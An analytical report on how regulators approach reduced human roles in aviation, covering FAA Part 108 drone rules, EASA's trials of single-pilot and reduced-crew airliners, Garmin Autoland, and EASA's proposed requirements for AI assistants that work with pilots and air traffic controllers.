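Drone operators in the United States may not normally fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Those who do rely on individual waivers and exemptions, which the industry association AUVSI calls a "patchwork" in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. A waiver can involve a lot of evidence for a narrow permission. NASA wrote a full safety case for small-drone flights that it planned to begin in January 2023, and both the case and the waiver covered only operations at its Langley centre in Virginia.

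Part 108 would replace this with a general rule. The FAA published the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, in August 2025. It covers low-altitude uses such as package delivery, farming, surveying and training, but does not list passenger transport. The drones could still weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), which is close to the weight of the EH216-S.

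The rule is not yet in force. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final text since 10 July 2026. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final version may differ from the proposal on any of the points below.

#### Supervisors without a pilot's certificate

FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes two jobs that the proposal would create for operators who need a certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including whether staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate.

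The operator would have to train them instead. Certificated operators would need a training programme and a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding and controlling risks. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes this as a move from licensing individuals to recurrent training run by the operator and fitted to each role. Such training can suit the job better than a general examination, since a delivery-drone coordinator has little use for much of what a pilot learns. The disadvantage is that the company decides how good its courses are and benefits from keeping them short, while the FAA would see the quality of the training mainly through its oversight of the company.

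NASA's experience suggests the training may need to be substantial. Petty, Buck and Glaab describe a course at Langley that used theory, simulators and live flying to turn ground station operators into remote pilots in command for flights beyond visual line of sight. However, NASA kept a pilot in command, whereas Part 108 drops the certificate because the aircraft should require less of the person supervising it.

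#### The limit on manual control

That reason depends on section 108.810 of the proposal, which requires "simplified user interaction". In *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone*, the Chinese manufacturer DJI objects that the rule as drafted would accept only highly automated drones, whereas people fly most drones today by hand with a remote controller. DJI has an obvious interest because it sells those drones, but it has a point about some uses. A rescue team looking for someone on a cliff may want to move the camera a metre to the left, and the programmed commands may not include that.

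The FAA's position is internally consistent. If coordinators cannot fly the aircraft by hand, the operator need not show that they can do it well over a delayed link, and a lapse in their skill cannot cause a crash. The automation then has to handle every situation or end the flight safely. The CAAC chose a middle course with the EH216-S, keeping manual flight but confining it within the envelope. Under that approach, an applicant has to show both that the automation can cope alone and that the crew can use the manual mode when they choose to.

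According to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, manufacturers would also submit evidence about the automation for "airworthiness acceptance" based on industry consensus standards, instead of seeking a type certificate case by case. How well the coordinator's role in an emergency is tested will therefore depend largely on the human factors requirements in those standards.

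#### Relying on other people's pilots

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants to keep the present rules, which are based on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast.

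The association's objection concerns safety as well as its members' convenience. A rule that makes the crewed aircraft give way takes operator credit for a pilot who has no connection with the drone company, has no training from it, and must spot a small object against the ground. The FAA can reasonably reply that cheap broadcasting equipment would solve the problem for anyone who fits it. For aircraft without it, the safety case depends on the pilot's eyesight, and an applicant relying on that should have to show how far away a pilot can see the drone. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026.

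### How far design can replace piloting skill

Both approvals are based on the assumption that a well-designed aircraft can make up for a person's lack of flying skill. A small American trial with vertical-takeoff aircraft gives this some support. Three licensed pilots flew with a simplified control system modelled on existing cockpits. Three people with no flying experience used a more automated system, in which the control stick set the aircraft's path directly and failures were handled automatically. Both groups flew the same route with the same failures, and the non-pilots flew more safely and more precisely.

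With three people in each group, one unusually good or bad performer could have changed the result. The pilots and non-pilots also used different systems, so the trial cannot separate the effect of experience from that of automation. Pilots might have done better still with the second system. However, the trial shows that a novice with good automation can handle failures that the designers foresaw, which is encouraging for the kind of control that the CAAC and the FAA have in mind.

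Piloting also involves judgement, such as deciding when to abandon a flight, where to land if the planned site is blocked, and what to tell a frightened passenger. Automation can narrow these choices but will not remove them all. The trial did not test how one person would make them for several aircraft at once.

### One supervisor and several aircraft

Suppose that each aircraft needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When one of a supervisor's ten aircraft needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs it is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. With 20 aircraft, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17 per cent.

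The supervisor of 20 aircraft would still look underemployed, because for about 82 per cent of the time no aircraft would need attention. An applicant who measured only average workload could easily conclude that the supervisor could handle more aircraft, even though one call in six would come while another aircraft was already in difficulty.

The weak assumption is that aircraft need help independently of one another. A thunderstorm or a failed mobile network affects every aircraft in the area at once. Each aircraft can still need help 1 per cent of the time in total, but some of that time comes from events that affect the whole fleet together.

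| Aircraft per supervisor | Chance that a call meets another, if all causes are independent | If a tenth of the need comes from shared events | If half comes from shared events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 13% | 51% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 52% |
| 20 | 17% | 24% | 55% |

(To get the third column for ten aircraft: a tenth of calls come from a shared event and certainly meet others. The remaining nine-tenths meet another about 8 per cent of the time, which adds 7 percentage points.)

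If only a tenth of the need for attention is shared, ten aircraft are about as bad as 20 independent ones. Sharing has an even larger effect on the length of the queue. Independent faults will usually leave one aircraft waiting behind another, but a shared event leaves all of them waiting. If each needs a minute of attention, the last of 20 waits 19 minutes. Average workload does not reveal this problem. With half of the need shared, the supervisor of 20 aircraft has nothing to deal with about 90 per cent of the time, so the job looks more comfortable than it would with independent faults.

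A supervisor cannot help an aircraft that has lost its link, so each aircraft has to follow its own programmed response, as the CAAC requires of the EH216-S. The supervisor may have the most difficulty when the link returns and 20 aircraft reappear, each partway through its response and several perhaps heading for the same landing site. Using two network providers makes it less likely that many aircraft will lose contact at once, unless both providers depend on the same mast or power supply.

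A delay in reaching a ground supervisor matters more when an aircraft cannot safely wait long. A small delivery drone that can land itself in an empty field may never need a quick answer, and a remotely driven train can usually stand with its brakes on. An air taxi over a city may have less time, because its battery is limited and its passengers may be ill. An applicant should therefore state the longest safe wait for each kind of call and compare it with the expected wait when one event causes many aircraft to call at once.

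#### What experiments have found

The arithmetic treats the supervisor as a perfect worker who deals with one call after another. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 highly automated missiles in a simulation. The participants redirected missiles in flight to urgent targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compared this result with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

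The calculation for independent faults rises smoothly between 10 and 20 aircraft, so it provides no basis for a particular limit. In the experiment, performance declined markedly within that range, probably in part because people lose track of the overall situation as well as having to queue their tasks. However, 12 would be wrong as a general limit. Redirecting missiles kept the participants busy, whereas a supervisor whose aircraft seldom need help must stay alert through long quiet periods. That supervisor might manage more than 12 aircraft on an ordinary day but far fewer in a storm.

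Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that the Part 108 proposal would let one supervisor oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some circumstances, such as after the system passes a particular validation check, though some experts found the distinctions inconsistent. A convincing check would put the people who will do the job through a long uneventful shift, then a single fault, and then a storm or network failure affecting the whole fleet. Evaluators would record how long the last aircraft waited for attention and how many aircraft could not safely have waited that long. Only applicants at SAIL 6 must appraise emergency workload and delays under the UK objective, so a fleet at SAIL 4 could meet that objective without these figures.

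## Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Airliner manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight that now needs two, which is a smaller step than taking the pilot out of the aircraft. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

The manufacturers brought two proposals to EASA. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots fly together except in the cruise, when one flies alone while the other sleeps. Long flights that now carry extra pilots to allow for rest could then operate with two, but this creates a new handover, from a pilot who may be overloaded to one who has just woken up. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing, with no other pilot aboard to take over.

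### What the second pilot contributes

Two pilots divide the work. Usually one flies while the other handles the radio and checklists. They also check each other, so one can stop the other from shutting down the wrong engine. If one falls ill, the other lands the aircraft.

Rule 25.1523 for large aeroplanes requires the minimum crew to be sufficient for safe operation, taking account of workload and access to the controls. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that one pilot could in principle satisfy this rule if EASA removed the separate operating rule that requires two. Authorities already accept a single pilot in some small jets, such as the HondaJet, if the autopilot and other listed equipment work. They do so partly because these jets carry few people, whereas an airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many.

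The second pilot's hardest contribution to replace is taking over when the other pilot falls ill. On scheduled US airline flights in the 1980s, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with a single pilot. These figures show how much depends on having a second pilot present, but calculating how often pilots fall ill would also require the number of hours flown.

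Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, put the probability of sudden, complete incapacity in airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about 10⁻⁶. If this is a rate per flight hour, and an authority wants losses from this cause to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic equipment failures, whatever replaces the second pilot may fail in at most one in 1,000 cases of incapacity. This is only a rough guide to what an authority might require, because the 10⁻⁹ limit was written for equipment.

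Partial incapacity is far more common. In a survey for the same project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacity in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, about 2,000 times the figure for sudden collapse. The survey did not define subtle incapacity, and the answers probably include severe tiredness. A tired or confused pilot is also harder for a machine to detect than an unconscious one. A button that the pilot must press every few minutes, like the vigilance device in a train cab, would detect a collapse but could miss a confused pilot who still presses it.

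In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacity, and Zon and Roelen use this as the benchmark for anything that replaces the second pilot. They judge that cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors do not yet match it. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, though cargo flights may not carry any. A pilot who fell ill at a random moment between checks would wait seven and a half minutes on average, five times the benchmark.

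### EASA's simulator trials

EASA used money from the EU's research programme to commission a study of both proposals. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it, working with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Italian consultancy Deep Blue and two smaller partners. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator trials of the cruise proposal.

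#### Nine crews in an A350

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the co-pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. In the other, one hydraulic system failed, and a second failed as the captain returned.

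The captains waited awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, and researchers brought them back two or three minutes after the co-pilot called. They were not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, a delay meant to represent sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Both pilots rated their own workload and awareness afterwards.

| Median rating | Sick passenger | Double hydraulic failure |
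|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot's mental demand before the captain resumed duty (0 to 10) | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Co-pilot's mental demand afterwards | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Co-pilot's awareness before the captain resumed duty (higher is better, maximum 70) | 39.0 | 32.8 |
| Captain's awareness in the same period, after returning | 49.6 | 46.9 |

The captains had missed the start of each emergency, yet they rated their own awareness higher than the co-pilots rated theirs. The A350's status pages may have brought the captains up to date quickly, as most of them said, or they may not have known what they had missed. One captain overlooked an official notice about Lisbon airport and first chose to divert there. An applicant could not distinguish between these explanations using self-ratings, and would need to stop the simulator and ask the captain factual questions about the aircraft and the weather.

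The co-pilots' decisions are more informative. In eight of the 18 runs, the co-pilot began a diversion before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the destination. One co-pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it was closed. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off a second warning. However, no crew flew either scenario with both pilots present throughout, so the trial cannot show how many of these mistakes a normal crew would have made or caught.

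The trial also showed how pilots treat handover rules. For the hydraulic failure, the co-pilots had a checklist instruction to recall the captain at the first amber caution, and all nine did so within a few minutes. For the sick passenger, they had to use their own judgement, and five of the nine waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Several said they would hesitate to wake a captain for nothing. Once back, the captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, for instance by calculating landing distances. Their help will have lowered the workload that the trial was trying to measure. The rule-breaking also weakens any safety case that relies on groggy pilots to sit still during an emergency.

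#### Five crews in an A320

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) let the resting pilot actually sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. They planned for ten crews to fly twice each but recruited only five, which flew once each. The crews arrived at three in the morning. The first officer slept in the cockpit while the captain flew, and electrodes recorded the first officer's brain activity.

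For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period of two and a half hours and had the same engine fire 40 minutes after it ended. The newly woken crews took an average of 1.0 minute to press the fire button and 1.2 minutes to release the first extinguisher, compared with 0.9 and 1.0 minutes for the others. But one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

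These times are encouraging, but the test was fairly mild. Both woken pilots with usable sleep recordings were in the lightest stage of sleep, and people woken from deep sleep are usually groggier. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. With three crews, an authority can learn more from one unfit pilot than from three similar reaction times, because the safety case has to cover flights on which a pilot is unfit.

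Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and some believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots had slept only 3.6 hours on average beforehand and could not use coffee or snacks to stay awake, so they were probably more tired than they would be on a normal flight. Even so, the proposal would leave a tired pilot alone with nobody else awake to notice.

### The hazards that remained and what EASA did next

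Some of the remaining hazards are physical. At 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a sudden loss of cabin pressure. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. The pilot at the controls has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, slightly longer than the average interval between toilet visits. If that pilot has to leave, the colleague who takes over may still be groggy.

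Zon and Roelen found nothing that could replace the second pilot's cross-checks for every decision. A computer can check that a pilot has selected the right pump, but it cannot yet check whether a diversion is wise. Airbus's stated aims include detecting drowsiness, reducing workload, making failures easier to manage and allowing the pilot to take a lavatory break safely. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of how they would achieve these aims, so the researchers could not assess the systems on which the manufacturers' case depends.

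The study concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for the cruise proposal, and that flying with one pilot throughout would require solving several further problems. The trials were too small to show that either proposal is unsafe. But the burden of proof lies with those who want the change, so the lack of evidence was enough for EASA not to proceed.

EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce a "smart cockpit", which would monitor the crew's alertness and lighten their work, in aircraft that still have two pilots. It is also writing special conditions for the new equipment. In January 2025, five months before the final reports, it had already moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). Introducing the monitoring system while there are still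 two pilots allows its performance to be checked against them, including how often it misses drowsiness or raises a false alarm, and the second pilot is there if it fails.

Training is a smaller obstacle. Zon and Roelen expect pilots to need courses on the briefings before and after a rest, and simulator practice in handovers and emergencies. They think existing simulators would be adequate and the extra cost would be modest. Flying alone for the whole flight would require more training, including practice in working with support staff on the ground.

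### How unions and manufacturers replied

Pilots' unions had opposed both proposals from the start. In a position paper, the European Cockpit Association argued that putting economic gain first tends to harm safety. After the study, an international pilots' federation called the result "a clear validation" of its concerns, though "not a final verdict", in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. That summary is fair, even though unions have jobs as well as passengers to protect, because the study found the gaps they had described and did not rule the idea out.

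Their economic argument is also stronger than it may look. Zon and Roelen expect little financial benefit unless regulators let crews who rest in this way work longer days. But pilots in the A350 trial pointed out that a flight planned to the new limit might be unable to reach its destination if the lone pilot woke the other early, so every call for help could mean a diversion. That would discourage lone pilots from asking for help when they should.

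The manufacturers argue that existing cockpit automation, with new systems and procedures, can make up for the absent pilot. Airbus is expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025). The manufacturers' case will remain hard to assess until they publish trials of the proposed equipment.

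### An assistant that runs the checklist

One candidate for that equipment is software that takes over the second pilot's checklists. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype from Cranfield University and Rolls-Royce in a simulator set up as an Airbus A330. Their study, *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, appeared in the Royal Aeronautical Society's journal.

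The prototype assistant responded to overheating engine oil by working through the engine shutdown checklist. It displayed each step with a countdown of five to ten seconds, during which the pilot could intervene, and then carried out the step. The researchers varied whether it also announced its actions aloud or moved the throttle levers. Four pilots each flew six or eight short scenarios as the only pilot left on the flight deck. In half of the scenarios the pilot was in the seat, and in the rest the pilot returned to find the assistant already working through the checklist.

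The pilots liked the idea of handing over routine steps but disliked how this assistant did them. The countdown drew their attention away from flying, and they worried that the assistant would shut down the wrong engine. The aircraft could not hold its height on one engine, so they wanted to arrange a descent with air traffic control first, but the assistant kept going through the checklist. Its spoken commentary competed with the radio. If a pilot intervened, the assistant switched off completely and left the checklist half finished.

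The same four pilots had helped design the assistant and estimated how long each step should take. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their user-centred process was not sufficient. This gives some support to Hou's criticism of human-centred design, because the pilots' estimates for single steps did not reveal how the checklist would conflict with the descent and the radio calls. But user testing revealed the conflict in time for another round of design. The pilots suggested longer delays or a button to start the assistant when they are ready.

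Saunders and colleagues based their findings on interviews and did not measure whether the assistant reduced workload or errors. Four pilots are enough to find design faults of this kind, but to get a certificate, an applicant would have to compare lone pilots using the assistant with ordinary two-pilot crews, and include runs in which the assistant chooses the wrong engine.

### A co-pilot on the ground

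Another option is to move the second pilot to a control station. *User-centered design process for a high-risk future aerospace system* (Findeisen, Küls and colleagues, 2023) describes a design by DLR and the University of Applied Sciences in Osnabrück. A remote co-pilot monitors several aircraft and helps one of them through busy phases, such as a difficult departure. In an emergency, a second specialist takes over and supports only that aircraft.

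The team interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers, watched crews at work, built mock-ups and revised them after feedback. DLR also ran a simulation in which the two pilots sat apart, connected by sound and one-way video. The pilot outside the cockpit was less able to cross-check because they did not see everything the cockpit pilot did. The designers therefore added a panel that lists each of the cockpit pilot's actions in real time.

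The panel should help a remote co-pilot catch up, but it records an action only after the pilot has taken it. A co-pilot in the next seat can see the pilot reaching for the wrong switch and object. To give a remote co-pilot the same chance, the cockpit would have to announce critical actions and wait for the co-pilot to agree. This would add the delay of the data link and would fail if the link failed. Findeisen and colleagues describe the design process rather than measured performance, and leave tests of a working prototype in realistic flights for later.

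It is also hard to avoid sharing ground pilots between flights. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that giving every flight its own ground pilot would save no salary costs and would make communication harder. If several flights share a ground pilot, a storm can leave them queuing for help, as in a drone fleet. Separate emergency specialists shorten the queue only if enough of them are on duty for the worst day.

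Neither a remote co-pilot nor a checklist assistant solves the problem of a pilot becoming incapacitated near the ground, where there may be no time to wait for another person. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that an airliner with one pilot would have to be able to fly and land by itself. The pilot would then mainly monitor the automation and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. An applicant would need much of the evidence required for an aircraft with no pilot, plus evidence that one person can stay alert for hours and then make good decisions.

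### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, a system already in service in small aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop on the runway without a pilot. It can start by itself if it determines that the pilot is unable to fly, or a passenger can start it by pressing a button.

With this design, a passenger with no training only has to press a button to land the aircraft. The design still takes some operator credit, because the passenger has to realise that the pilot is ill, remember the button and press it in time. A convincing trial would seat people who had heard only the normal safety briefing beside a pilot who pretended to collapse, and record how many pressed the button and how soon.

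The first use in a real emergency did not test this. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. According to Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, Autoland activated automatically, and the conscious pilots decided, after some initial confusion, to let it continue. The aircraft landed safely at an airport near Denver. It had received the system only that February, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

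The flight shows that automatic activation and landing can work outside a test programme. But one success in one attempt is weak evidence of their reliability, because it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The main evidence is still the testing done for certification.

It also exposed a fault in communication. According to a Particle.news summary, *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, the automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", although the operator later said that neither pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* at first repeated the error. Clearing the runway was the right response either way, but in other circumstances, controllers who believe that nobody aboard can fly might be unprepared for a pilot who takes back control.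 An interaction-centred specification would include a way for conscious pilots to correct the message.

Autoland's safety argument is that when the only pilot of a small aircraft collapses, the likely alternative to using the system is a crash, so even an imperfect system saves lives. Airlines cannot simply adopt this argument, because an airliner already has a second trained pilot, and a system that replaces that pilot has to perform as well as the pilot does.

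## AI assistants for pilots and air traffic controllers under the European proposals

The checklist assistant that Saunders and colleagues tested followed a procedure written in advance. Manufacturers can also build assistants with machine learning, in which software gets better at a task by processing data. Such an assistant might compare diversion airports for a pilot or suggest a landing order to an air traffic controller. The usual methods of checking aviation software are poorly suited to these assistants, because engineers cannot trace each output back to a written requirement. EASA has therefore proposed separate rules for AI, including provisions on human-AI teaming, in which an AI system makes decisions or takes actions alongside a person who oversees it.

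EASA calls its approach human-centred, but several of the provisions specify what information the operator and the AI must exchange and how they divide the work. This is interaction-centred design in Hou's sense, although EASA does not use that term.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies an AI system by how much it decides and what the human can still do about those decisions. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) sets out four levels, and EASA's guidance divides three of them in two. The examples for Levels 1A and 1B below come from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on 120magl, a website about drone rules. The other examples are illustrations.

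| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to an operator's decisions | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1A | Adds to the information an operator uses | A weather radar enhanced by AI |
| 1B | Helps an operator decide | Suggestions for a better route |
| 2A | Decides or acts under supervision, in cooperation with the operator | Carrying out agreed checklist steps |
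| 2B | Decides or acts under supervision, in collaboration with the operator | Working out a diversion with the pilot and sharing the tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | A drone that flies alone until a distant supervisor orders it to land |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and no human can override it | A drone that nobody can redirect |

The difference between cooperation and collaboration matters most for certification. In EASA's March 2024 concept paper, a cooperating AI system helps the operator reach the operator's own goal, follows a division of tasks fixed beforehand, and reports what it has done. A collaborating system works with the operator toward a common goal, shares an understanding of the situation, and can change the plan and the division of tasks along the way.

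The checklist assistant would be Level 2A if it used machine learning. It took over a fixed set of steps and kept to them even when the aircraft needed to descend. A Level 2B assistant would have to recognise that the descent had become urgent, suggest delaying the shutdown, and perhaps offer to handle the checklist while the pilot talked to air traffic control. EASA's paper illustrates this kind of teaming with an imaginary cockpit assistant called Proxima.

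In a control tower, a Level 2A assistant might send routine taxi instructions along routes the controller had already approved. A Level 2B assistant might plan the runway sequence with the controller, object to a change that would delay an urgent flight, and take over departures when arrival traffic became heavy.

If the division of tasks between the human and the AI is fixed, a test team has one arrangement to examine. If either can take on any of six tasks, there are 64 possible arrangements (2⁶), plus the changes between them. The adaptive automation in the architecture behind IMPACTS allows this kind of changing division.

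*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Kairós Aeroespacial, the developer of a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The system organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, which fits Level 1B. But if pilots came to accept nearly everything such a system recommended, it would in effect be making the decisions, whatever its official level. An authority should therefore look at how often operators reject bad advice in trials, as well as at who takes the final action.

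### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA described the 2024 concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, meant to give applicants early notice of what the agency might expect. The paper was never binding, but it could affect a particular aircraft because EASA could refer to it in a certification review item. This is a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a question the existing rules leave open.

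On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which turns much of this guidance into detailed specifications with accompanying acceptable means of compliance. The specifications apply to AI in aviation generally and do not yet cover how a maker of large aeroplanes or a provider of air traffic control would use them within the rules that govern it.

The notice covers Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl, it excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning while in use, and systems with a high safety impact that combine machine learning with other techniques. For other systems, the applicant grades each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect on safety. The grade helps determine how much assurance the applicant must provide.

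Operator credit matters again here because the proposed rules exclude assistants whose failure could be catastrophic. Suppose an assistant proposes too small a gap between two landing aircraft. If the applicant assumes that the controller will notice, the failure may be graded as moderate, and the assistant falls within the rules. But if the controller will probably accept the proposal and no other safeguard catches the error, the aircraft could collide, which puts the assistant outside the rules. An optimistic assumption about the controller could therefore decide whether EASA considers the system at all, so the agency should ask for evidence supporting that assumption before accepting the hazard grade.

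EASA also moved over-reliance, the tendency to trust a system too much, from its ethics assessment to human factors. The change appears in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. The move should lead to better evidence, because an ethics assessment can consist of a reasoned document, whereas a human factors specialist will want to see whether real operators catch the system's mistakes.

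In June, after comments on the notice had closed, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules.

#### The AI Act and the position in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, tell users what they need to know, and make human oversight possible. The Act applies to aircraft mostly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that later aviation rules on AI take those requirements into account. EASA wrote the notice in response and wants the same framework to cover parts of aviation that Article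 108 does not.

The Act's article on human oversight is therefore applied in the cockpit through aviation specifications, and EASA judges the evidence. This arrangement is sensible because a general law can require that a person be able to override a machine, but an aviation authority is needed to assess whether a pilot can do so during an approach in bad weather.

EASA's consultation list shows that comments on the notice closed on 10 March 2026, a month later than first announced. Six months later, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second notice, planned for 2026, had not been published either. EASA will use it to fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation, so until the agency adopts both, applicants still have to agree an approach with it for each project.

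### What the human factors provisions require

According to 120magl's summary, the notice's provision on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, covers explanations, shared awareness, changes in the division of tasks, and error management. The 2024 concept paper has a longer chapter on the same subjects. The table outlines what an applicant would have to show, with over-reliance added where EASA now places it.

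| Subject | What the applicant has to show | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | The operator gets a clear explanation, in suitable detail and early enough to judge the AI's output | The exchange |
| Allocation of tasks | Both partners can follow who is doing what, including after a change | The exchange |
| Shared awareness | The operator's picture of the situation and the AI's data agree well enough for joint work | The exchange |
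| Error management | The design makes errors less likely, and helps the operator find and correct those that occur | Both |
| Over-reliance | Operators go on checking the AI and notice when it is wrong | The operator |

#### Explanations

An explanation is useful if it helps the operator tell good advice from bad. A test team can measure this by giving controllers a mixture of sound and faulty proposals, with explanations in half of the runs. If controllers who see the explanations accept 90 per cent of both the sound and the faulty proposals, the explanations have not improved safety, even if the controllers say they are clear.

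The applicant has to decide for each output whether the operator needs a reason at once, later or only on request, because the time available to read it varies. A pilot choosing a diversion airport in the cruise may have several minutes to read why the assistant prefers a particular airport. A controller who has to send an aircraft around has only seconds, and a paragraph of reasons would get in the way.

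Pilots' unions doubt that explanations can achieve everything regulators want from them. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also warned that an AI system may produce made-up solutions without alerting the user that it has reached the limits of the conditions it was designed for. EASA replied that its proposals address this through explanations, robustness testing and in-service monitoring.

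The union has found a real weakness. The fluent reason that software gives for a recommendation may not match the calculation behind it, and a false reason can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Better explanations will not fully solve this, so an applicant also needs a separate check that detects when the system is outside its tested conditions, and trials in which the system gives a wrong answer with a plausible reason.

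#### Allocation of tasks and shared awareness

When tasks can move between partners, each may leave a task to the other. Suppose a tower assistant has been handling departures and the controller takes one back to deal with a sick passenger. If the assistant returns all departures but the controller assumes it returned only that one, several aircraft will wait for instructions that nobody is preparing. A designer can prevent this by showing the owner of every flight on the screen and requiring the new owner to accept each transfer. To test the design, evaluators would interrupt controllers during a transfer and ask who was responsible for each aircraft.

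The term *shared awareness* needs care because software has stored data, not awareness. An applicant can test whether the assistant's data agree with the person's understanding. Evaluators could pause a simulation and ask the controller where each aircraft is, what it will do next and what the assistant is planning, then compare the answers with the system's records. They should also deliberately create a mismatch, such as a maintenance vehicle that the controller can see from the window but is missing from the assistant's data. The controller then needs a quick way to correct the assistant, so a display that only informs the controller would fail this test even though it would pass an ordinary usability test.

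#### Error management

Both the human and the assistant can make errors. A controller may type the wrong flight number, or the assistant may misinterpret a radio call. The design has to make both kinds of error less likely and limit their consequences, for instance by having the assistant repeat a critical instruction back before acting on it.

When an assistant also watches for the operator's errors, most of its alerts need to be correct. If a controller makes one serious error in 1,000 instructions, and the assistant catches every such error but also flags 1 per cent of correct instructions, about ten of every eleven alerts will be false. Controllers would soon learn to dismiss them. The applicant should therefore test the assistant on traffic that resembles an ordinary day, and report false alerts alongside the errors caught.

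#### Over-reliance

A more accurate assistant can leave the combined system no safer if controllers check its proposals less carefully. For example, if an assistant makes one proposal for each flight at a tower with 400 flights a day, and one proposal in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, controllers receive a bad proposal every two and a half days on average. If they catch 95 per cent of these, they miss one about every 50 days. An improved version that is wrong only once in 10,000 proposals makes a dangerous mistake every 25 days. But controllers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking closely, and if they now catch only half, they still miss one about every 50 days.

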